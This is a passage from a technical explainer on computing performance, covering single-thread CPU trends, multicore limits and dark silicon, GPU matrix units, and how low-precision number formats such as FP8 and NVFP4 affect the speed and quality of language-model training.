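The average clock rose sevenfold between the first two versions and by only 16% over the next two. Top speeds still rose somewhat, because modern processors can raise the clock until they get too hot. The textbook's chart includes a 3.2 GHz Xeon from the early 2000s and, near the end, another Xeon with the same base clock that can boost to 5.1 GHz.

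### What SPEC CPU measures

A faster clock is only one way to make a core faster, so clock rates alone understate progress. SPEC CPU measures how long real programs take. Its integer programs, which work mainly with whole numbers, include a C compiler, a Perl interpreter, a video compressor and a chess program. For each one, the tester divides a fixed reference time by the measured run time. The score is the geometric mean of these ratios:

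> score = (ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₚ)^(1/p)

A machine that halves every run time doubles its score. The "speed" version of the test times one task, and the "rate" version runs many copies at once and measures total throughput. The score reflects the memory as well as the processor, and it also reflects the compiler because the tester has to compile the programs first.

SPEC replaces its benchmark programs every several years, so raw scores from different versions are not comparable. Researchers link the versions through machines that have a score on both. Wang and colleagues multiply old scores by the average ratio of new to old scores on those machines, and this conversion explains 70 to 83% of the variation in the new scores. It is accurate enough to show a long-term trend, but not to compare one machine from 2001 with one from 2021.

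A bigger problem is that a "speed" score does not always measure a single core. Some compilers automatically divide a program's loops among several cores, and Hennessy and colleagues note that the fastest integer scores since 2007 have relied on this. In the 2006 version, which had 12 integer programs, libquantum influenced the results far more than any other program. If a compiler made just one of the 12 run 100 times faster and the others did not change, the overall score would rise by a factor of 100^(1/12), or about 1.47.

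The newest version, SPEC CPU 2026, moves further from measuring single-core speed. SPEC (2026) released it in May, with more explicit parallelism in the integer speed programs so that they can use chips with many cores. SPEC still describes the speed tests as comparing the time to complete single tasks, but a single task can now use several threads, each a sequence of instructions running on one core. Anyone extending the single-thread trend with the 2026 programs will have to select results that used one thread.

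### Single-thread speed since 2000

Hennessy and colleagues divide the growth of the fastest integer scores into periods:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years |
| since 2015 | 9% | 8 years |

The last row substantially corrects an older figure. The lecture slides *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1* reproduce a chart from the textbook's previous edition that gives growth of 3.5% a year since 2015, or a doubling every 20 years. That figure covered very few years, and according to the caption, there were too few results from the 2017 programs to plot. Single-thread progress has slowed a lot, though not to the near halt that the older figure suggested.

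A second series, which runs to 2025, supports the higher figure. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits a trend line to the integer results for each version of the test and finds annual growth of 14.2% for the 2000 version, 13.9% for the 2006 version and 10.5% for the 2017 version.

Compounded from 2000 to 2025, the textbook's rates give a gain of about 70-fold and Shape of Code's give about 20-fold. Nearly all of the difference comes from the years before 2007, when the textbook's record-holders improved much faster than the average machine. From 2007 to 2025 the two series grew by almost the same amount, 8.5-fold and 8.2-fold. If growth had continued at 52% a year, the gain since 2000 would have been about 35,000-fold.

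Automatic parallelisation probably accounts for little of the growth up to 2011. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, removed the results that used it, leaving 5,052, and still found growth of about 21% a year after 2004, compared with the textbook's 23%. Preshing's check ends in early 2012, though, and later chips have many more cores to divide the work among.

Karl Rupp's data set, *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020), plots single-thread performance, clock rate, power, transistor count and number of cores. Rupp finds that single-thread performance kept rising slightly after 2010 and attributes this partly to better power management, which lets a busy core use power that idle cores don't need.

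Most of the other gains come from finishing more instructions per clock cycle. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) analyzes 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024 and identifies caches, memory bandwidth and branch prediction as the likely causes. A branch is a point where a program can continue in two ways. A modern core predicts which way the program will go, continues on that path, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. If a core has 60 instructions in progress and a quarter of them are branches, it has to predict each branch correctly 99.3% of the time to be right about all 15 branches 90% of the time, because 0.993 to the power 15 is 0.90. Few ordinary programs are that predictable, so keeping more instructions in progress gives smaller and smaller gains.

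### Several slow cores instead of one fast one

Chip makers turned to multicore processors because a fast core uses much more power than a slow one. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, fitted a curve to the most efficient of 20 Intel and AMD processors from the 45 nm generation. If q is a core's SPEC score, its power in watts is:

> P = 0.0002q³ + 0.0009q² + 0.386q − 0.03

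A core with a score of 20 uses about 10 watts, and one with a score of 40 uses about 30. Two of the slower cores together do as much work as the faster one while using two-thirds of the power. They also take up slightly less silicon, according to the same study's curve for area.

This only works if the program can keep both cores busy. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one core, and 10 of those minutes are steps that have to happen in sequence. On 8 cores the job takes 10 + 90 ÷ 8 = 21 minutes, so it is 4.7 times faster. On 64 cores it takes 11.4 minutes, or 8.8 times faster. No number of cores can bring it under 10 minutes. This is Amdahl's law. If s is the serial share of the original time and n the number of cores:

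> speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

| Serial share | 8 cores | 64 cores | 1,024 cores | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 39 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 10 |

Amdahl's law also covers improvements other than extra cores. In general, n is how much faster the improved part runs, and s is the share of time that does not improve. Hu measured a 4-bit training run that was 1.47 times as fast as the 16-bit one, on hardware with four times the peak speed. Amdahl's law predicts this speedup if 43% of the original time benefited fully from the faster arithmetic and the rest did not benefit.

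Hennessy and colleagues partly blame Amdahl's law for the slowdown after 2011, and Hennessy (2020) writes that it ended the "easy" multicore era. Supercomputers have got round it by solving bigger problems. Suppose a job on 64 cores spends 10 minutes on serial work and 90 minutes on parallel work that keeps every core busy. One core would need 10 + 90 × 64 = 5,770 minutes, so the speed-up is 58-fold. If the job were instead a fixed size and took one core 100 minutes, 10 of them on serial work, 64 cores would speed it up only 8.8-fold. Solving bigger problems, an approach known as weak scaling, doesn't help someone who needs the same problem solved faster. But Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues (2023), in *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing*, credit it with more of the speed of machines such as Frontier and Fugaku than they credit to finishing a fixed problem sooner.

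### Dark silicon

Even a perfectly parallel program is limited by power, because transistor density has grown faster than the power of each transistor has fallen. MIRI's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013) defines dark silicon as the part of a chip that has to stay switched off at any given time because of this limit.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked whether the processors of 2024, five generations after those of 2008, would be 32 times as fast. They combined their curves for power and area with projections for future transistors, and modelled a set of highly parallel programs. For each generation they then searched for the best mix of large and small cores that would fit within a fixed area and a fixed power budget. The number of cores was the smaller of two limits:

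> cores = min(chip area ÷ area per core, power budget ÷ power per core)

When the power budget supported fewer cores than the chip had room for, part of the chip had to stay dark, or unpowered. The more optimistic of the two projections, from an industry roadmap, put a core's power at 8 nm at 12% of its 45 nm level. The chip would have room for 32 times as many cores, but running them all would take 32 × 0.12 = 3.8 times the power budget. The search found designs that worked better than simple copies of the old core, but 21% of the chip was still dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. The projected average speed-up by 2024 was 7.9-fold instead of 32-fold.

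The roadmap assumed that clocks would be 3.85 times as fast at 8 nm as at 45 nm, which proved far too optimistic. The conservative projection assumed a 34% increase, much closer to what happened. Slower clocks reduce performance, but they also reduce power, leaving less of the chip dark. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the conclusion that power, not the number of transistors, would limit multicore chips.

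Designers couldn't power a whole chip at once, so for a while dark silicon seemed a good place to put specialised circuits that each switch on only for the tasks they suit. Matsuoka and colleagues argue that this made sense while transistors kept getting cheaper. Now that transistor costs are flat or rising, an idle circuit costs as much as a busy one. This matters less for a phone, whose processor is a small part of its price, than for a supercomputer, where processors make up more than half the purchase cost.

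### Why GPUs kept getting faster

GPUs avoided part of the stall because their work suits simple hardware running at moderate clock rates. A program can calculate each pixel of an image, or each entry in the product of two matrices, without waiting for the others, so very little of the work is serial. GPUs also need little of a CPU's branch-prediction circuitry, so designers can use the space for arithmetic units. Matsuoka and colleagues describe GPUs as descendants of the vector processors in older supercomputers, and attribute most of their success in scientific computing to high memory bandwidth, which keeps the arithmetic units supplied with data.

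Parallelism alone did not remove the power limit. In the 2011 dark silicon study's models, GPU-like chips also fell short of the 32-fold target. The modelled designs did not include matrix units, which reduce the energy a chip uses for operations other than arithmetic.

Before a processor can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. These steps use 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, according to *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2024). A half-precision (16-bit) multiply-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead takes 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. These figures are for a 45 nm process, so only the proportions are relevant to current chips.

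A matrix unit spreads the overhead over many operations. To multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, the size that Nvidia's first tensor cores handled, a chip has to calculate 16 results with four multiply-adds each, or 64 in all. Dividing Dally's energy figures by the number of multiply-adds gives:

| Half-precision instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic | Overhead | Total per multiply-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
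| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 31.5 pJ |
| Four-element dot product | 4 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 9 pJ |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | 64 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 2.2 pJ |

The matrix instruction uses about 14 times less energy per multiply-add overall, even though the arithmetic itself takes slightly more (1.7 picojoules instead of 1.5).

Dally lists the matrix instruction's overhead as 22%. That doesn't quite match the other rows, because 30 picojoules is 27% of 110. The 22% is close to the overhead's share of the total energy, 30 out of 140. With either figure, the overhead falls from about 20 times the useful work to about a quarter of it.

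Only programs that consist largely of matrix multiplication benefit from this saving. Neural networks do, which is why the specialised circuit was worth the chip area. The table excludes the energy used to move data to and from memory, so the saving for a whole chip is smaller.

In Dally's chart of Nvidia chips, the P100 does 21 trillion operations a second. Its successor, the V100, which introduced matrix units, does 125 trillion, about six times as many. Both figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, so the increase did not come from using shorter numbers.

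### The trend for AI chips at a fixed number format

Rahman found that throughput for 16-bit arithmetic grew 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, with the number format held constant. The trend for 32-bit arithmetic is similar. Rahman attributes this growth to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI, and says that matrix units and number formats made for machine learning added further gains. At 36% a year, throughput rises about 22-fold in ten years, while a single CPU thread improving at 9 to 10.5% a year gets only 2.4 to 2.7 times faster.

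The comparison somewhat favors the AI chips, since the first figure is a peak for a whole chip and the second is a measured speed for mostly single-core programs. Epoch AI, which publishes Rahman's analysis, takes its performance figures from manufacturers' datasheets. Its database covers more than 180 GPUs and similar accelerators but no CPUs. It includes GPUs that have been used to train a notable AI model or that a major cloud company rents out for machine learning, plus other chips clearly made for that purpose. Chips that nobody bought are therefore probably underrepresented. Many entries also lack figures that the manufacturer did not publish.

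Per-chip performance trends also include gains from making chips larger. Peak 16-bit performance rose 18-fold from the V100 to the B300, but the B300 has two dies and the V100 has one, so performance per die rose ninefold.

Dally's figures roughly show how much larger chips and more power contributed over the longer period from 2012 to 2024. The peak speed of Nvidia's chips for running neural networks rose about 5,000-fold, including large gains from using fewer bits. Operations per unit of energy rose 1,250-fold, so the remaining factor of four came from extra power, which grew about 12% a year. Dally also counts a factor of two for die size. With four times the power and twice the silicon, each square millimetre gives off about twice as much heat as in 2012. Under Dennard scaling, the heat per square millimetre would have stayed the same.

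## Number formats and what fewer bits buy

Part of the 5,000-fold gain in Dally's chart came from storing each number in fewer bits. How much of such a gain a program can use depends on how much accuracy it can give up.

### How a computer stores a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, and the rest hold the significand, which contains the digits:

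> value = ± significand × 2^exponent

In floating point, 13 is 1.625 × 2³, where 1.625 is the significand and 3 is the exponent. In binary, the significand normally begins with 1, so the computer stores only the digits after the point, called the fraction. Extra exponent bits widen a format's range, and extra fraction bits put its values closer together. The 8-bit format E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, and can hold every whole number from 8 to 16. E5M2, which has 5 exponent bits and 2 fraction bits, can hold only the even numbers in that range, so a program has to round 13 to 12 or 14.

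| Format | Bits per value | Exponent + fraction bits | Range | Step above 1 | Early hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 11 + 52 | 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10³⁰⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | CPUs, 1980s |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 + 23 | 10⁻³⁸ to 3 × 10³⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | CPUs, 1980s |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 + 10 | 10⁻³⁸ to 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.001 | Nvidia A100, 2020 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 + 7 | 10⁻³⁸ to 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 | Google TPU v2, 2017 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 + 10 | 0.00006 to 65,504 | 0.001 | Nvidia P100, 2016 |
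| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 + 2 | 0.00006 to 57,344 | 0.25 | Nvidia H100, 2022 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 + 3 | 0.016 to 448 | 0.125 | Nvidia H100, 2022 |
| INT8 | 8 | none | −128 to 127 | 1 | Google TPU v1, 2015 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 2 + 1 | 1 to 6, times a scale | 0.5, times a scale | Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 2 + 1 | 1 to 6, times a scale | 0.5, times a scale | Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 |

The ranges leave out a few smaller, less precise values near zero, such as 0.5 in the 4-bit formats. INT8 holds only whole numbers, so a program that uses it for fractions must track a scale separately.

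FP16 and BF16 divide their 16 bits differently. BF16 has the range of FP32 but very coarse steps. *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) lists 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as three consecutive values. FP16 has finer steps, but its largest value is 65,504. Google Cloud reports that BF16 worked as well as FP32 for a wide variety of neural networks, which suggests that these networks need range more than precision.

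Nvidia, Arm and Intel published the two 8-bit layouts in September 2022, according to *FP8-LM* (2023). *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for a network's weights (the parameters that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate results). It recommends E5M2, with its wider range, for gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each weight needs.

### Why narrower numbers are faster

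A multiplier circuit works much like long multiplication on paper. It combines every bit of one significand with every bit of the other and adds up the results, so its size grows roughly with the square of the significand's width. With the leading 1 included in the width, WikiChip lists 24² = 576 combinations for FP32, 11² = 121 for FP16 and 8² = 64 for BF16. The same rule gives 16 for E4M3 and 4 for a 4-bit float.

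A whole chip gains much less than the rule suggests. The rule implies that a 4-bit multiplier is 16 times smaller than a BF16 one, but the GB200's peak throughput is only four times as high in 4-bit formats as in BF16. The circuits that line up exponents, add the products and move the data don't shrink as fast as the multipliers. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) reports that FP8 multiply-add units are 50 to 180% less efficient than INT8 units, even though FP8 significands are narrower.

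Peak speed also depends on which formats the chip's designers favour. On Nvidia's GB300, moving from BF16 to 8 bits doubles peak throughput, and moving from 8 to 4 bits triples it. Nvidia's 6-bit format is no faster than its 8-bit ones.

Memory savings follow the bit count more closely. The weights of a model with 550 billion parameters take up 1,100 gigabytes in BF16 and about 310 in NVFP4. A chip that generates text has to read the weights from memory repeatedly, and those reads also take less time with fewer bits.

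### One scale for many numbers

A 4-bit float with a sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit can hold eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The largest is only 12 times the smallest non-zero one, far too narrow a range for a neural network. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) describes the usual remedy, a block of low-bit numbers that share one scale:

> value = shared scale × low-bit number

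MXFP4 has 32 values per block, and each block's scale has to be a power of two. NVFP4 has 16 values per block and stores each scale in E4M3, which can also represent values between powers of two. E4M3 has a limited range, so NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale for the whole array.

Suppose a block contains 27, −19, 13, −11, 7, −5, 3 and −1, and the rest of its values are zero. For simplicity, let NVFP4's array-wide scale be 1.

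- NVFP4 divides the largest magnitude by 6, the top 4-bit value, which gives a scale of 4.5. E4M3 can hold 4.5 exactly. The block can now hold the magnitudes 0, 2.25, 4.5, 6.75, 9, 13.5, 18 and 27.
- MXFP4 can't use 4.5. Nvidia's software rounds it up to the next power of two, 8, and the available magnitudes become 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32 and 48.
- An MXFP4 block also has 16 more places. If one of them contains 60, the scale has to be at least 10, which rounds up to 16. The magnitudes are then 0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 48, 64 and 96.

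| Original | NVFP4, scale 4.5 | MXFP4, scale 8 | MXFP4 with a 60 in the block, scale 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 | 24 | 24 |
| −19 | −18 | −16 | −16 |
| 13 | 13.5 | 12 | 16 |
| −11 | −9 | −12 | −8 |
| 7 | 6.75 | 8 | 8 |
| −5 | −4.5 | −4 | −8 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total error | 6 | 12 | 20 |

The coarser scale doubles the error, and the outlier elsewhere in the longer block raises it further. At a scale of 8, none of the numbers is close to 32 or 48, so two of the eight magnitudes are unused.

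Software can also choose the MXFP4 scale by the reference rule reproduced in *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025). For the block without the 60, that rule gives a scale of 4, which cuts 27 down to 24, and the total error is again 12. Nvidia rounds the scale up because cutting values off in this way has disrupted training in an 8-bit format.

The scales take up memory too. *MXCode* (2026) gives the storage per value as the element's bits plus the scale's bits divided by the block size. This is 4 + 8 ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits for NVFP4 and 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits for MXFP4, so NVFP4 needs 6% more memory.

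### What 8-bit training loses

A typical neural network layer uses three matrix multiplications in each training step. One is in the forward pass, which produces the prediction, and two are in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. "FP8 training" usually means that most of these multiplications take 8-bit inputs.

DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is evidence that FP8 works at large scale. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes running most matrix multiplications in FP8 and a few sensitive operations in wider formats. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the parts kept in wider formats as the embedding module (which turns tokens into numbers), the output head, the attention and normalisation operators, and the gates that choose which sub-networks process a token. DeepSeek used a separate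 scaling factor for every group of 128 values or every 128 × 128 block.

Adding up the products was also a problem. According to *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), Nvidia's FP8 units kept only 14 significant bits of each running total. At that precision, values between 8,192 and 16,384 are 1 apart, so adding 0.4 to a total of 10,000 any number of times leaves it unchanged. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial totals to FP32 after every 128 elements.

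*DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, reports that with these measures, the relative error against BF16 training stayed below 0.25%. That figure comes from two test models, not the final one. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's FP8 trials used models with 16 and 230 billion parameters.

### What 4-bit training loses

For its 2025 study, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once mostly in NVFP4 and once mostly in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. Its test scores were similar:

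| Test scores (%) | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Mathematics, average | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual, average | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Common sense, average | 77.29 | 76.75 |
| Code, average | 59.52 | 56.67 |

Nvidia suspects that noise explains the lower coding score. But if noise can lower one score by almost three points, it can also explain the 4-bit model's lead in the multilingual tests. The scores are too noisy to show how much a 1.5% higher loss affects performance on these tests.

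Nvidia's comparison of MXFP4 with NVFP4 allows a rough estimate of how much extra training 4-bit formats need to match BF16. After one trillion tokens, the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model was about 1.5% above BF16 with NVFP4 and about 2.5% above it with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to close that one-point gap with NVFP4. At that rate, closing the remaining 1.5% gap to BF16 would take roughly 60% more tokens. The true figure is probably higher, because loss falls more slowly as training goes on.

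Developers can close much of this gap by switching to a wider format near the end of training. When Nvidia switched the 12-billion-parameter model's forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training, the gap shrank from 1.5% to 0.5%, and only about 6% of the total computation ran in the wider format.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had the largest 4-bit pretraining run with a published loss comparison. The model has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token. It trained on 20 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which works out to about nine times the arithmetic of the 2025 run.

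To compare 4-bit training with BF16, Nvidia copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion. The loss gap between the 4-bit model and the copies averaged less than 0.4%. It was about the same at the start of all three tests, so it did not seem to grow as training went on. But Nvidia did not train a model entirely in BF16, and the gap to one could be larger because each copy started with weights from 4-bit training. Training later became unstable, but the copy that had switched to BF16 had the same problem, so the 4-bit arithmetic is an unlikely cause.

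Smaller models with complete BF16 runs for comparison show larger gaps. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several methods. After one trillion tokens, the gap was just under 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and just under 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller, respectively, than with Nvidia's 2025 method.

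The chip maker AMD reports a smaller penalty for MXFP4, but on much weaker evidence. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a 20-billion-parameter model needed 5% more steps in MXFP4 than in BF16 to reach a target loss. They checked the loss only every 768 steps, and 5% is exactly one interval, so the test could not have detected a smaller difference. The run also covered only about 2 billion tokens, whereas Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit methods did not settle until well past 150 billion.

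Some projects use 4-bit numbers mainly to save memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the weights of the model's sub-networks to MXFP4 in the later stages of training, then converting them to FP8 for the arithmetic. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes emulating MXFP4 on older chips that have no 4-bit arithmetic. On a 671-billion-parameter model, this lowered peak memory use and sped up training, and convergence was comparable to that of FP8 training.

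### How 4-bit training stays stable

Rounding errors do little harm if they cancel out. Suppose many gradients have a scaled value of 0.2. The nearest 4-bit values are 0 and 0.5, so ordinary rounding turns them all into 0, and the weights never change. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbours at random, with the closer one more likely. Here it picks 0.5 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.2.

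Stochastic rounding increases the error in each individual number, so Nvidia uses it only for gradients, where many errors average out. When Nvidia tried it on the weights or activations of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling.

Outliers cause a different problem, because a single large value forces a coarse scale on its whole block. Many 4-bit methods first mix the values with a Hadamard transform, a set of additions and subtractions that spreads a large value over its neighbours. For example, it turns the block (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). If a program transforms both matrices in a multiplication, the transforms cancel, so the product changes only by rounding.

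A third problem is weights that flip back and forth between 4-bit values. Training changes each weight by far less than a 4-bit step at a time, so programs keep a master copy of the weights in a wider format and round it for each multiplication. If a master weight moves from 2.49 to 2.51, its 4-bit version jumps from 2 to 3. AMD's software finds weights that keep flipping and moves their master copies to the nearest 4-bit value. This cut the extra training steps from 20% to 5%. Three other techniques made single operations more accurate but did not improve the full training run, so a small rounding error in one block, as in the example above, does not guarantee better training.

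Even with these techniques, some layers seem to need more than 4 bits. In Nvidia's 2025 study, training diverged when every linear layer (one that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights) used 4 bits. The last layers were the most sensitive, and their weight gradients tended to have the largest rounding errors. With Agrusa and colleagues' improved method, the 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when all its layers were in NVFP4, but it trained normally with the last 15% in BF16. Nemotron 3 Ultra also kept the last 16 of its 108 layers in higher precision, along with its attention projections and several other parts.

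### Low precision as a smaller model

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits and looked for a formula to predict their loss. The best fit treats a low-precision model as if it had fewer parameters. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and P bits per number:

> loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E
>
> N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

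A, B, E, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. N_eff is the effective number of parameters, and the cube appears because the weights, activations and attention calculation each lose accuracy. The study assumes compute is proportional to N × D × P, so halving the bits halves the compute needed for each operation.

These formulas give an optimal number of bits. The loss depends only on N_eff and D, so the cost of reaching a given loss is proportional to P ÷ (1 − e^(−P/γ))³. This expression is smallest when P is about 1.9 times γ, however large the computing budget. Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits, and an optimum of 7.5 implies a γ of about 3.9:

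| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Cost of the same loss (16-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 |

These values are calculated backwards from the optimum, but they agree with the study's warning that training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. Going from 16 bits to 8 makes training 1.4 times as efficient, rather than twice as efficient. Going from 8 to 4 makes it less efficient.

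The exact numbers don't apply to current 4-bit training. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to integer formats and to models with at most 220 million parameters, though they checked it on models with up to 1.7 billion. They also rounded only in the forward pass. In the table, a 4-bit model needs 3.6 times as many operations as a 16-bit one to reach the same loss. Nvidia's results with NVFP4 suggest a factor closer to 1.6, partly because 15% of the network stayed in BF16.

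Later studies kept the idea of an effective model size but changed the details. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula of Kumar and colleagues fits low-bit floating-point formats poorly. The paper also predicts that beyond some amount of data, more low-precision training makes a model worse, although larger models and smaller blocks raise that amount. Nemotron 3 Ultra showed no sign of this decline up to 16 trillion tokens, possibly because the model is so large.

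*QuEST* (2025) shifted the optimum to 4 bits by using a better rounding method. Four bits gave a slightly better trade-off than 3 bits and a clearly better one than anything wider. The optimum therefore depends on the training method as much as on the number format. According to Agrusa and colleagues, the earlier Quartet study linked errors in the forward pass to a smaller effective model, and biased rounding in the backward pass to a smaller effective dataset. Kim and colleagues' formula combines the same two effects. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) points out that there is still little theory behind any of these formulas.

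### When half the bits gives less than twice the speed

Amdahl's law accounts for the part of a job that a narrower format does not speed up, and one more division accounts for any extra training:

> useful speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − a) + a ÷ r] ÷ t

Here *a* is the share of the original time that benefits from the narrower format, *r* is the ratio of peak speeds, and *t* is the factor by which the number of operations must grow to reach the same quality. If halving the bits doubles the peak speed, *r* is 2, and the useful speed-up is 2 only if *a* and *t* are both 1. If 15% of the original time does not benefit and the model needs 10% more training, the useful speed-up is 1.58.

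Real training runs fall much further short. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4 made training only about 20% faster than BF16 for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens. Thinking Machines Lab used NVFP4 for its Inkling 2 Small model, which has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active per token (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The company's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* reports gains over 8-bit training of 8% in pretraining, the main stage of training on general text, and 20% in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trial and error.

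| Run | Change of format | Peak ratio | Measured speed-up | Share of time that benefited (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu's 8-billion-parameter model | BF16 to NVFP4 | 4 | 1.47 | 43% |
| Dory1.0-4B | BF16 to NVFP4 | 4 (assumed) | 1.20 | 22% |
| Inkling 2 Small, pretraining | MXFP8 to partly NVFP4 | 3 | 1.08 | 11% |
| Inkling 2 Small, reinforcement learning | MXFP8 to partly NVFP4 | 3 | 1.20 | 25% |

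The last column is the formula solved for *a* with *t* set to 1. It is only a rough guide, because converting numbers to 4 bits also takes time. Inkling 2 Small used NVFP4 only in the forward pass of its expert layers (the sub-networks that each handle some of the tokens). The forward pass accounts for one of every three matrix multiplications, so even if training consisted only of matrix multiplications, the speed-up could not have exceeded 1.29.

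The extra training needed to close the loss gap reduces the measured speed-up. At the rate of 36% more tokens per percentage point, closing a gap of 0.4%, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, would take about 13% more tokens. A run with Hu's speed-up of 1.47 would still reach the same quality 1.3 times faster than BF16. With a gap of 1.5%, it would be slightly slower.

Text generation can come closer to the ideal. If reading the weights takes up most of the time, speed depends on the bits per value, including the scales. Going from BF16 to the 8-bit format MXFP8, which takes 8.25 bits per value, then speeds up generation by a factor of 1.94. Going from MXFP8 to NVFP4 speeds it up by a further factor of 1.83.

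### Below 4 bits

At most two halvings remain, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1, and they would save less than the earlier ones. An 8-bit scale for every 16 values adds half a bit per value at any width, so storage would fall from 4.5 bits per value to 2.5 and then to 1.5, a threefold reduction instead of fourfold. Little is left to save in the multiplier either, because it already handles only four combinations of bits. The narrowest block-scaled formats that Nvidia lists for Blackwell's matrix units have 4 bits.

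Ternary models limit each weight to −1, 0 or 1, so multiplying by a weight becomes adding, subtracting or skipping a number. Each weight carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A program can pack five weights into 8 bits, because five weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and 8 bits can represent 256. Kumar and colleagues cite BitNet, a family of binary and ternary models, as evidence that training such models works at scale. They add that changes to a network's architecture can close much of the gap to full precision.

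But these models use very few bits only for the weights. Current GPUs need both inputs of a matrix multiplication in the same precision, so the arithmetic still runs in a wider format and training takes no less compute. Once the model is trained, the smaller weights give a chip less data to store and read.

Rounding a finished 16-bit model to 2 or 3 bits avoids low-precision training, but it works less well as training runs get longer. Kumar and colleagues found that the damage from rounding grows with the number of training tokens per parameter and rises exponentially as the number of bits falls. For some models, more training data made the rounded version worse. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) describes a separate study in which low-bit rounding harmed fully trained models much more than larger or undertrained ones.

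To speed up training, both the weights and the activations have to use fewer bits. *QuEST* reports stable training with both at 1 bit. But if compute falls in proportion to the number of bits, a 2-bit model has to keep more than half the effective parameters of a 4-bit one to be worthwhile. In the table based on Kumar and colleagues' formula, it keeps only a quarter. QuEST's method does better, but 3 bits still did slightly worse than 4, so no published result here shows a gain in training efficiency from going below 4 bits.

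## Double-precision results from low-precision hardware

Many simulations need more than the 4 or 8 bits per number that neural networks can work with. A climate or combustion model calculates a long series of small time steps, each starting from the result of the previous one, so rounding errors can build up until the simulation fails. Scientists therefore use FP64 by default.

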